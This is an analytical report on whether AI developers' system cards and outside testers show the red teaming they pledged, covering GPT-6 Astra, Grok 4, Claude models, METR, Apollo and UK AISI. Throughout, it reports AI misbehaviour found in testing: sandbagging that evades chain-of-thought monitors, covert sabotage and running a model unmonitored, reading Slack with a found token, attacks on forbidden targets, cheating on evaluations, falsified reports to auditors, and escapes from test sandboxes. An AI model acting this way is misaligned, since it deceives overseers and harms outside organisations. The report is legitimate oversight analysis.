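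Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and a safety adviser to xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run dangerous-capability evaluations but gave no results. If he was right, the most serious accusation is false. But his statement doesn't establish that xAI did the red teaming it promised at Seoul, because such evaluations need not include it.

The card dated 20 August, six weeks after launch, does not show whether xAI tested Grok 4 before release. It reports results for the versions "now available to our customers" and gives no dates for the tests. The missing dates matter more than usual because xAI changed the system prompt after launch. Users had found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering some questions and that, when asked for its surname, it picked up an internet joke and called itself "MechaHitler". Grok 4's good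 results on refusing harmful requests depended partly on instructions in the system prompt, so the August figures cannot show how the model would have performed on 9 July.

xAI also mentions "third-party testing" of Grok 4's ability to carry out cyberattacks, without naming the tester or giving a date. That is too little to establish that outsiders red-teamed the model before release. The best-supported finding is that xAI did some testing at some point, published it late, and has not shown how much came before the launch.

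xAI has kept publishing cards since then. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 17 November 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is from 7 April 2026. Cards for two later models followed under the name SpaceXAI, which the company now also uses. A card's existence does not settle what kind of report it is. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, the company gives its primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities, so that customers know where it is most useful. The next one, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, is clearer than the Grok 4 card about what the company tested: unless the card notes otherwise, the results come from the final deployed checkpoint.

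## Reading system cards for internal red teaming and risk coverage

Even a hundred-page system card published on time may not show that anyone tried to break the model. Companies scatter their statements about red teaming across chapters on robustness, safeguards and risk levels, and they use the term for several kinds of work. To judge whether a company kept its promise of internal red teaming, a reader has to gather those statements and assess each by the same criteria.

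### Seven things to look for

1. Who attacked the model: the developer's own staff, people outside the company, or another AI model.
2. How long they worked, ideally in hours or days per person. Computing time is a fair measure only for automated attacks.
3. What they could use: only the finished product, or also the model's hidden reasoning, the rules behind its safeguards or a version trained not to refuse.
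4. Which safeguards were on. Tests without them show how the model itself behaves, and tests with them show what a user could get out of the product.
5. What the attackers found, with numbers or at least a level of severity.
6. What the developer fixed, and whether anyone attacked again after the fix.
7. Whether the findings affected the release, for example through a delay, a restriction, a new safeguard or a stated reason for going ahead anyway.

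A system card's clearest account of red-teaming may be in an appendix added after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers what was then the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI published it on 3 September and revised it on three later dates that month. Its clearest account of people attacking the system by hand is in an appendix dated 29 September, which anyone who read only the launch-day card would have missed. That appendix covers "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and handle a user's email and other work. OpenAI has since published a card for GPT-6 Cyber and an addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra, both listed on its *Deployment safety* page.

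The table applies the seven questions to two red-teaming exercises in the Astra card. One is a search for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and the other is the manual testing of dots.

| | Jailbreak search on Astra | Manual red teaming of dots |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked | OpenAI's red-teamers, using automated attackers | Internal and external teams; no head count |
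| How long | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured portion; no dates | Not disclosed |
| Access | The model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies | Realistic workspaces filled with synthetic data |
| Safeguards | On | Rules on when dots must ask the user were in force; others not specified |
| Findings | New jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits; no count | Weaknesses in handling sensitive information and seeking confirmation |
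| Fixes | OpenAI added mitigations and was still testing them | OpenAI changed the rules and retested selected scenarios |
| Effect on release | Fed into an internal report behind the launch decision | OpenAI judged the remaining flaws hard to exploit and went ahead |

Both columns are good evidence that internal red teaming took place. OpenAI reports failures as well as successes and describes what it did about the failures. The jailbreak search also went further than most outsiders could, because the attackers could see why an attempt had failed and adapt the next one.

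The figure of 200,000 GPU-hours does not show how long the testing lasted, because one chip would need almost 23 years to do that much work, while a thousand chips would need just over eight days. The figure also covers only the computing time of the model under attack, for one part of the effort. OpenAI leaves out the attacking models, so the true total is higher, and it does not report how many staff hours went into designing attacks and reading the results.

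The entry on fixes is the weakest part of the jailbreak column. OpenAI wrote that it had implemented mitigations for the new jailbreaks and continued to test them, but it did not report how many of the jailbreaks still worked on launch day. It was more open in the dots appendix, where it acknowledged that known vulnerabilities remained and said that most attacks needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

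### Telling red teaming from a test score

In a benchmark, every model gets the same questions, whereas a red-teamer adapts to what the model does. Many tests in current system cards fall somewhere between the two, and a company can truthfully describe most of these as related to red teaming.

One example is OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts, written by attacker models such as GPT-Red, the company's automated red-teaming system. OpenAI ran the set on several models without their production safeguards. It reports that Astra withstood 98.2% of the attacks in the category of severe biological risk, compared with 10.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For cybersecurity, the figures were 91.5% and 59.0%. The attackers had been instructed to break earlier models, so a large improvement over those models is partly a result of the test's design, as OpenAI acknowledges. Half of the prompts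 came from an attacker model that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, which makes the result more convincing. Still, the benchmark reuses prompts from earlier red teaming, so it cannot discover a new kind of attack.

In a second test, which is automated red teaming, the attacker model converses with Astra, reads its answers and changes strategy. The scoring is stricter, because Astra passes only if it resists every attempt in a budget of *n*. If a model resists each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it resists all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that resists 91.5% of single attacks would then resist ten in a row only about 41% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has resisted one version of an attack is more likely to resist the next, but the example shows why a refusal rate above 90% can still leave a persistent attacker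 with a good chance of success.

A result of zero failures also needs careful interpretation. OpenAI sent dots simulated email in 100 test runs, each with 334 harmless messages and 166 attacks, and no attack succeeded. That is a strong result, but if the true failure rate were 3% per run, a tester would still see 100 clean runs about one time in twenty.

In the card's most striking cyber tests, OpenAI had its experts direct Astra to attack a web browser and the core of an operating system, with up to 64 subordinate agents and almost no human guidance. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some security protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It also produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours. The experts supervised for safety but could not share ideas or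 steer the work. The exercise is therefore a dangerous-capability evaluation of what Astra can do alone, rather than a test of attacks on Astra itself. A skilled criminal working with the model might achieve more.

OpenAI also took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and reran the last step with Astra in a simulated environment. An automated monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra found a secret access token inside a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. The exercise was not red teaming, because nobody was trying to provoke misbehaviour, but it found a problem that a team focused on jailbreaks could easily miss.

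The pledges do not require human attackers, so automated red teaming counts as internal red teaming if the company's staff design and direct it. It is better suited to harms that a program can recognise, such as a working exploit or a leaked password, than to deciding whether a long conversation with a distressed teenager went wrong.

#### Activity and result

A statement that testing took place is weaker evidence than a finding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions in its introduction "targeted red-teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology capabilities" and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. Readers have to look in later chapters for what the red-teamers found. The partner feedback is not red teaming, because partners who try out a product for their own work are not trying to break it.

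OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens with the decision to treat three models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. This risk level is the company's conclusion, not a finding, and checking it requires the test scores, the thresholds and the reasons for choosing them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that intensive automated red teaming before GPT-5.6 found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests, and that the company improved its safeguards against them. This gives readers a finding and a fix, but no count.

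Numbers from different companies are rarely comparable. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* sets Anthropic's report of preventing 96% of prompt-injection attacks during tool use, or 99.4% with additional safeguards, beside a score of 0.86 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page. The OpenAI score instead measures whether a model obeys its developer's system-level instructions when they conflict with others. Anthropic's two figures are comparable, and the drop in failures from 4% to 0.6% shows why it matters which safeguards were on.

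### Did the findings matter for the release of Astra?

The best evidence that developers kept their pledges is in cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", a level it had never assigned before in this field. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had already determined that Astra might reach that level and had tightened its internal controls by encrypting saved versions of the model, monitoring all their use of tools and pausing work that did not meet the new rules. For the launch, it began its programme for security professionals with a limited set of organisations.

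OpenAI has not published its full reasoning for the release. It describes the safeguards chapter as a summary of an internal report that informed its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision to release. Readers can see that the company had a process linking tests to the decision, but they cannot check whether the group raised objections.

OpenAI released Astra despite some unfavourable findings. The company looks for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning, and it less often wrote down anything incriminating. OpenAI justified the release on the grounds that Astra also did better in tests of whether it respects restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes several of the system card's claims, including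 its interpretation of Astra's better behaviour as good news rather than a possible warning sign.

OpenAI's own results support the critic, because they give reason to doubt the tests the company relies on. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, or do badly on purpose, on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

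OpenAI had to tell Astra to do this, so the experiment shows that the model can do it but not that it tends to. Even so, the result makes low scores on the card's dangerous-capability evaluations weaker evidence that the model lacks those capabilities. High scores are still solid evidence that it has them. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result that weakens its own evidence of safety.

### Anthropic, Google and xAI

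Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, bases part of its safety case on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable model on general release. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). It found that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and saw no new cause for concern in it. The company had reasoned similarly two months earlier in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which covers tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, and concludes that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's best.

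This is reasonable if the stronger model is at least as dangerous in every respect, but OpenAI's reported results give companies reason to check. GPT-6 Sol is cheaper and generally weaker than Astra, yet it scored slightly higher on two of the four tests for the most serious biological risks. In one, which asks a model to predict how well coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, Sol scored 0.463 and Astra 0.45. Both scores were well below the threshold of 0.75 and the difference may be noise, but a model that is weaker overall may not score lower on every test of dangerous abilities. OpenAI nevertheless skipped all four tests for GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on the easier biology tests.

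Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that the model had become worse in some ways at responding to users who talk about suicide and self-harm, and that it could improve in some areas of child safety. Anthropic dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, and said it was working on the problem in training for future models. Customers who build other products on the model write their own system prompts, so the fix may not protect their users. The card discloses both the findings and the fix, but readers have to notice that the fix was mostly limited to claude.ai.

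Anthropic's cards are longer than its rivals', but length is a poor guide to disclosure. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card for that model with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, its flagship of late 2025. He complained that Google described many tests and indicated that it had learned a lot from them, but did not share the results. He found several cases of the same thing in Anthropic's card. In *GPT-5.6*, he made a milder complaint about OpenAI, whose cards leave out many things that Anthropic includes. These are one reader's opinions, but in the terms of the White House text, he describes Google disclosing its testing procedure without the results.

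Of the seven questions, xAI's Grok 4 card gives enough information to answer the one about safeguards, for its refusal tests. The first two can't be answered from the card because it omits dates and doesn't name the outside tester.

### Coverage of the five White House areas

The grades in the table are based on OpenAI's full card for Astra and the opening summaries of three Anthropic cards, where Anthropic sets out what it considers most important. "Result reported" means the company disclosed an outcome, "activity only" means it described testing without an outcome, and "nothing found" means the card contains neither. "Not graded" means the point remains undecided and is not a criticism.

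| Risk area | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological | Result reported for biology; no separate chemical result; nothing found on radiological risks | Result reported for chemical and biological weapons, as an overall conclusion; radiological risks not graded |
| Cyber | Result reported | Not graded |
| Tool use and system interaction | Result reported; nothing found on tests with physical equipment | Result reported for coding and computer use |
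| Self-replication | Nothing found under that name; activity and results on related abilities | Not graded |
| Societal risks such as bias | Result reported on self-harm and the protection of minors; nothing found on bias | Result reported on self-harm and child safety; bias not graded |

Google's handling of Gemini 3 Pro fits "activity only" for the tests Mowshowitz had in mind, but he did not sort those tests by risk area. The table also leaves out xAI, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but their omission is not evidence of what they did or didn't test.

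OpenAI ran four biology tests of whether Astra could help a novice with laboratory work and set a threshold for each. Astra scored 55.78% on questions about fixing virology experiments, above the threshold of 31%, which was based on strong human experts. It scored 41.36% on questions about published laboratory protocols, below the threshold of 54%. On a third test, of practical know-how, it answered 38 of 60 questions correctly (63.33%), below the threshold of 80%. OpenAI still treats that threshold as passed because it added 16 refusals to the correct answers, which raised the score to 54 of 60, or 90%. Counting refusals as correct is the cautious choice, since the model may have known the answers. Astra also passed the threshold on the fourth test.

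OpenAI prioritizes biological threats over chemical ones because the biological ones could be more severe, and it uses the biology results to set the level for the whole category. The card does not address radiological weapons, although the White House pledge includes them.

The cyber results are the most detailed. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI warned that this score may be inflated because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a version using only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra's success rate on that version was 31.5%. When companies report only the older benchmark, readers can't tell whether a high score reflects skill or memory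 of the flaws.

For tool use, OpenAI placed Astra in simulated offices with email, sales and project-management software and gave it ambiguous instructions. In 3.4% of cases, Astra caused harm the user had not intended, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With rules on when to ask for confirmation, the rates fell to 3.0% and 8.0%. OpenAI also planted a tempting but forbidden target in a set of very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In a separate simulation run by UK AISI, however, Astra attacked forbidden outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. The White House text also mentions control of physical equipment. OpenAI lists disruption of industrial control systems among the disasters it plans for, but this does not show that it tested the model for that risk.

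The entry on self-replication is the hardest to grade against the pledge because OpenAI tested some of the steps but does not report whether the model could complete all of them. To copy itself, a model would have to escape its restricted environment, obtain its own weights and start running them elsewhere. OpenAI instructed Astra to break out of flawed sandboxes and, in a separate experiment, to carry out secret sabotage such as transferring protected weights or starting an unapproved version of a model. In one run, Astra got a model working on an unmonitored system without alerting a specialised monitor. These experiments mainly measured whether Astra could hide what it was doing.

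Under societal risks, OpenAI reports that Astra improved on its predecessor in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and in all six categories of tests for users under 18. It reports no test of whether the model treats people differently by race, sex or religion. This is a clear gap, because bias and discrimination are the only examples of societal risk in the White House text.

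### Can secrecy or irrelevance explain the gaps?

The usual argument for withholding a result is that the details would help attackers. The White House pledge allows for this in areas such as dangerous capabilities, and the argument is clearly sound in some cases. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, and how the attacks worked, because the makers might not yet have fixed the flaws. It did the same for a set of 22 targets modelled on its internal systems, nearly all of which had previously unknown flaws. It also withheld its detailed scenarios for biological attacks, but showed them to selected outsiders for comment.

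OpenAI still published the results of the software tests. Astra defeated 10 of the 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol only one, and a criminal could not use these figures to work out how to repeat the attacks. In 2023, the UK government had likewise recommended publishing summary results and keeping methods private. The need for secrecy can therefore explain why a card omits the wording of a jailbreak, the name of a pathogen or the location of a flaw, but it is a poor explanation for omitting a result altogether.

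The number of jailbreaks that OpenAI's search found is a harder case. An attacker who knew that 200,000 GPU-hours had produced only two would have some idea of how hard the safeguards are to break, and might give up or search somewhere more promising. OpenAI can therefore reasonably object to publishing that number on launch day. The objection is much weaker for the share of those jailbreaks it fixed before release, and it does not apply to the dates of the testing or the number of people involved.

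Companies should also keep some details secret only temporarily. Once a software maker has repaired a flaw, OpenAI could name the product without much danger. Cards now have change logs and appendices, so companies could add the missing details to the same document.

The need for secrecy cannot explain the missing bias results, because publishing how often a chatbot gives worse career advice to women would not make anyone more dangerous. A company might withhold the steps a model took in a self-replication test, but it could still publish whether the model succeeded, as OpenAI did for attempts to break into real software.

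The other explanation is that the developer considered the area irrelevant to the model. The September 2023 text allows this, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the July text, which lets them argue only that not every model has to go through every test.

OpenAI may have left out tests with physical equipment because they are irrelevant to Astra, which it presents mainly as a model for work on computers. It may also consider tests for radiological risks irrelevant, if it believes that a chatbot adds little to what a person needs to build a radiological weapon, but it doesn't make that argument in the card. Irrelevance can't explain the lack of tests for self-replication, because a model that can break into well-protected systems without help has some of the skills it would need to copy itself. It also can't explain the lack of tests for bias, because the model answers questions from the general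 public, including about their health.

Companies have other reasons for leaving tests out, and these explain some gaps better. OpenAI used biology as a proxy for chemistry, and Anthropic relied on its assessment of a stronger model. OpenAI also retired two older cyber tests because its models had become too good at them, which is harmless if harder tests replace them. It dropped a protein-design test partly because some unfinished versions of its models had inferred from a variable name that each problem had only one right answer. OpenAI stated its reason for each of these decisions in the card, so readers can dispute it, but the bias and self-replication gaps have no stated reason.

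### Compared with 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, dated 8 August 2024, covers external red teaming, evaluations for severe risks and the safeguards OpenAI had built. OpenAI reported that in the fourth phase of human testing, red-teamers held live conversations with the model through the voice mode of its iPhone app, using a version that accepted sound and video and replied in speech. It asked them to explore what the model could do, look for new kinds of risk and attack the safeguards while these were still being built. They covered subjects including violence, self-harm and illegal sexual content.

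For Astra, OpenAI discloses far more about automated attacks, including how much computing power they used, what access the attackers had and what types of failure they found. It also gives many more comparisons with earlier models. But it gives no similar phase-by-phase account of its human red-teaming, and the one passage on manual testing of dots omits the dates and the number of testers. The 2024 card describes people using a phone to try to talk the model into something harmful, and identifies the version they tested. The Astra card is much better evidence of how well the model resisted automated attacks than of how hard OpenAI's own staff tried to break it.

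## Checking the outside testers: access, time and independence

Neither pledge sets terms for external red teaming, so to judge an outside test, readers need to know who chose and paid the testers, which version of the model they had and for how long, whether they could publish, and whether the developer had to respond. Since 2025, companies and testers have disclosed enough of these details for a rough judgement. The most common weakness is that testers had too little time.

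### What makes an outside test informative

The safeguards on a finished product can hide what the underlying model is able to do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that deeper access reduces false negatives, cases in which a model has a dangerous ability and the testers miss it. They distinguish three depths:

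- black-box access, with which testers can send prompts and read the answers;
- grey-box access, with which they can also fine-tune the model on their own data or see some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word;
- white-box access, with which they can inspect and alter everything inside the model.

Black-box access can include more than the name suggests, such as a version of the model trained not to refuse and the model's raw chain of thought. The chain of thought helps testers tell whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it or is deliberately underperforming. But testers can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts. In a 2023 paper, the UK government went beyond black-box access and asked for evaluators to be able to fine-tune the model.

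Deeper access also creates risks, because a tester who can examine a company's safety filters learns how to get round them, and a leak would help criminals or competitors. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. Their argument relies on analogy, and the companies' later negotiations with evaluators suggest that it has not fully persuaded the companies.

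The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers given three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. The drawback of a longer period is that the company may change the model before releasing it.

Payment is a less serious problem than it first appears. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some assessors decline the compensation. But even an unpaid tester has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, because testing the next model requires its permission.

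Developers keep the most control over publication. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released with that post require assessors to get its written approval before publishing. The excerpts also treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, including unreleased versions of public models. OpenAI would not normally release a version without safeguards, so it keeps control over results from such versions, which are often the most revealing.

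OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. Still, OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

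Developers are rarely required to respond to outside testers, but OpenAI did respond to them about gpt-oss, a set of models whose weights anyone can download. The company fine-tuned the models to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. It asked outsiders to review this work because few of them had the infrastructure to repeat it. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations, explained why it did not adopt the others, and at least partly addressed all six that METR considered most urgent. For example, OpenAI added training data containing biology protocols into which its o3 model had deliberately inserted errors, to make the fine-tuning more relevant to a test involving such protocols.

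OpenAI's account of the review matches METR's, and both describe changes to the work itself, which is good evidence that outside criticism had an effect. But the outsiders reviewed OpenAI's attack on its own models rather than carrying out their own, so the review is not evidence of external red teaming.

### Which testers count towards which pledge

Each grade in the table reflects how much the public can learn about a model before release from a typical test of that kind. A particular test may deserve a better or worse grade.

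| Tester | Main strength | Main weakness | Relevant promise | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted experts | Deep knowledge of a field such as virology | The developer chooses them and usually reports their findings | White House commitment 1; Seoul opening passage | Fair |
| Specialist evaluators | Their own methods and often their own reports | Little time; the developer may review publication | Seoul paragraph I; the red-teaming promises if they attack or probe the model | Good if they publish separately |
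| Government institutes | Public duty and no need for the developer's money | Access depends on the company's cooperation | Same as for specialist evaluators | Good if they publish separately |
| Public bounties after release | Many attackers with varied methods | Too late to influence the release | White House commitment 4 | Weak |

Contracted experts most closely fit the White House phrase "independent domain experts", although they are less independent because the company selects and pays them. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a model that answers any request. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert and a novice. OpenAI calls this "probing" and reserves "red teaming" for attacks on particular safeguards. The exercise counts towards both pledges under the broader meaning of red teaming, which includes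 looking for harmful capabilities.

Specialist evaluators' work is often more rigorous, but much of it is not red teaming. METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, estimates the length of software tasks a model can complete. It uses a fixed set of tasks, so it counts as an external evaluation under the Seoul commitments but not as red teaming.

Apollo Research comes closer, because it looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer or user. Apollo reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 would submit falsified measurements to auditors and break explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, though it deceived less often than o3. Apollo published these findings itself, so OpenAI's right of review does not keep all unfavourable results from the public. Apollo has also worked for other developers, and its *Scheming research*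 lists an assessment of Meta's Muse Spark from May 2026.

The bounties were narrow at first. In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who found that OpenAI's bounty excluded all problems with its models. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks and misuse. By 2026 OpenAI was paying for some jailbreaks. *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026), a post on the blog Agentic Phenomenology, describes a $25,000 prize for the first prompt to make GPT-5.5 answer five forbidden biology questions, with testing from 28 April to 27 July and all findings under a confidentiality agreement. If that description is right, the bounty helps to keep commitment 4, but it began after the model's release and the public may never learn what it found.

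Neither pledge requires a company to let a government test its models, nor does the UK government's Bletchley statement. But when a government institute does attack a model before release, its work clearly counts as external red teaming.

### The first government tests

UK AISI announced on 5 February 2024 that it had begun testing advanced systems before deployment. In April, Politico reported that several leading developers had still not given the institute access to their models before release. Both accounts can be true, because the institute could begin testing with only one willing company. But the report showed that Sunak's "landmark agreement" had not produced general access six months after the summit.

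The British and American institutes agreed on 2 April 2024 to test models jointly and to share access and staff. In August, the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

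These tests are much better evidence than the companies' general statements of support for government testing, because the institutes identified the models and gave their own accounts of the work. The testing also became more routine. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that both institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had worked on its recent models. It said that outside assessors received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates for o3. By December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), two years of testing had covered cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

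A published government test shows that the developer gave special access only if the test took place before release or used a version the public cannot get. In July 2026, the two institutes assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model after release, so governments can test it without the developer's help.

### How many days testers had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, though it had once allowed months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. The published record partly supports the newspaper's report but does not show a steady decline in testing time.

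The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's list of statements from system cards and testers' reports, compiled with an AI model and only spot-checked. The list omits the many releases for which nobody disclosed a testing duration.

| Release | Outside testers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch; length of access not stated |
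| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Recruited red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch, then more after it |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days in OpenAI's card, three weeks in METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI; US CAISI | 8 days; one week |
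| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI; US CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluator | 8 days |

The long testing periods for GPT-4 and GPT-4o were given to people OpenAI recruited individually, while the short ones were given to organisations with their own tests. Some of the apparent fall from months to days may therefore reflect a change in who did the testing. METR's time with OpenAI's models increased between o1-preview and GPT-5. The two figures for o3 probably agree, if OpenAI counted working days.

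Outside testers had more time with GPT-4o than OpenAI's own staff seem to have had for the final checks. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing through in one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A long period of external red teaming therefore does not prove that the last version before release was tested carefully.

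None of the specialist or government tests in the table lasted 20 business days, the figure in the EU's code. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest, at three weeks, although METR received its first checkpoint of the model four weeks before release. The EU published the code in July 2025, so the figure is not a fair way to judge whether companies kept earlier promises, but it gives some idea of how short the tests were.

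Apollo Research had little time to test Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch on 5 February 2026. It received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. It expected the necessary experiments to take a long time and decided not to give a formal assessment. To its credit, Anthropic reported this in its system card. But counting Apollo as one of the model's outside testers would mean counting a test that reached no conclusion. UK AISI had three working days with the same model, the shortest period in the table.

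#### GPT-5.6 Sol: what good access left open

METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. The model access was still black-box in Charnock and colleagues' sense, since METR did not report being able to fine-tune the model or inspect its internals.

The main measurement failed because the model cheated on some tasks by exploiting flaws in the test environment to find hidden answers. METR detected this more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these results robust.

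It nevertheless concluded that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research tasks, relying on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but using scores from the company under evaluation makes it less independent than a reader might assume.

METR also noted that if a later model misbehaves less often, ordinary tests before release cannot show whether its developer made it safer or training taught it to avoid detection. An outsider would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell the difference.

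### GPT-6 Astra from both sides

OpenAI and its outside testers agree on how well Astra can hack but give different impressions of how well it stays within limits. OpenAI's system card describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's own tests support this, including one in which Sol often attacked a forbidden target and Astra never did.

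The best outside evidence on capability comes from Irregular, a company that tests models on offensive cybersecurity. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for Sol. OpenAI did not write the challenges, though it worked with Irregular on the evaluation. Even so, a company has no obvious reason to want a finding that its new model is more dangerous than its predecessor.

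On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, UK AISI published a less favourable finding about Astra's behaviour. In its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on outside targets more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

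Several things could explain the difference. Sol may have tried to attack nearly as often but lacked the skill to finish. If so, counting only completed attacks would exaggerate the change in behaviour. Astra may also have learned to respect limits in situations like those in OpenAI's tests without doing so elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what can be concluded from its results. Customers might have seen fewer attacks with the safeguards on, but the safeguards do not explain why Astra did worse than Sol.

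The institute's separate simulation gives a different rate, with Astra attacking forbidden targets in 12% of runs. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since such results depend heavily on the scenario and on what counts as an attack. But they show that OpenAI's headline claim is too general, because Astra stayed within its limits better than Sol in OpenAI's tests and worse in at least one set run by a government.

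This is a good result for the pledge. Outsiders tested a pre-release version, at least one of them with safeguards off, and published findings under their own names. There is much less evidence of such testing for most other releases.

### Accidents during testing, and the 2026 pause

To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a tester has to let it try in an environment isolated from real systems. That isolation failed more than once in 2026. UK AISI found that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Anthropic separately disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and had entered outside organisations' systems (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI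 from going rogue*).

On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations. On 1 October, UK AISI described security changes to its own evaluations and the work that remained. METR also began investigating Anthropic's incidents.

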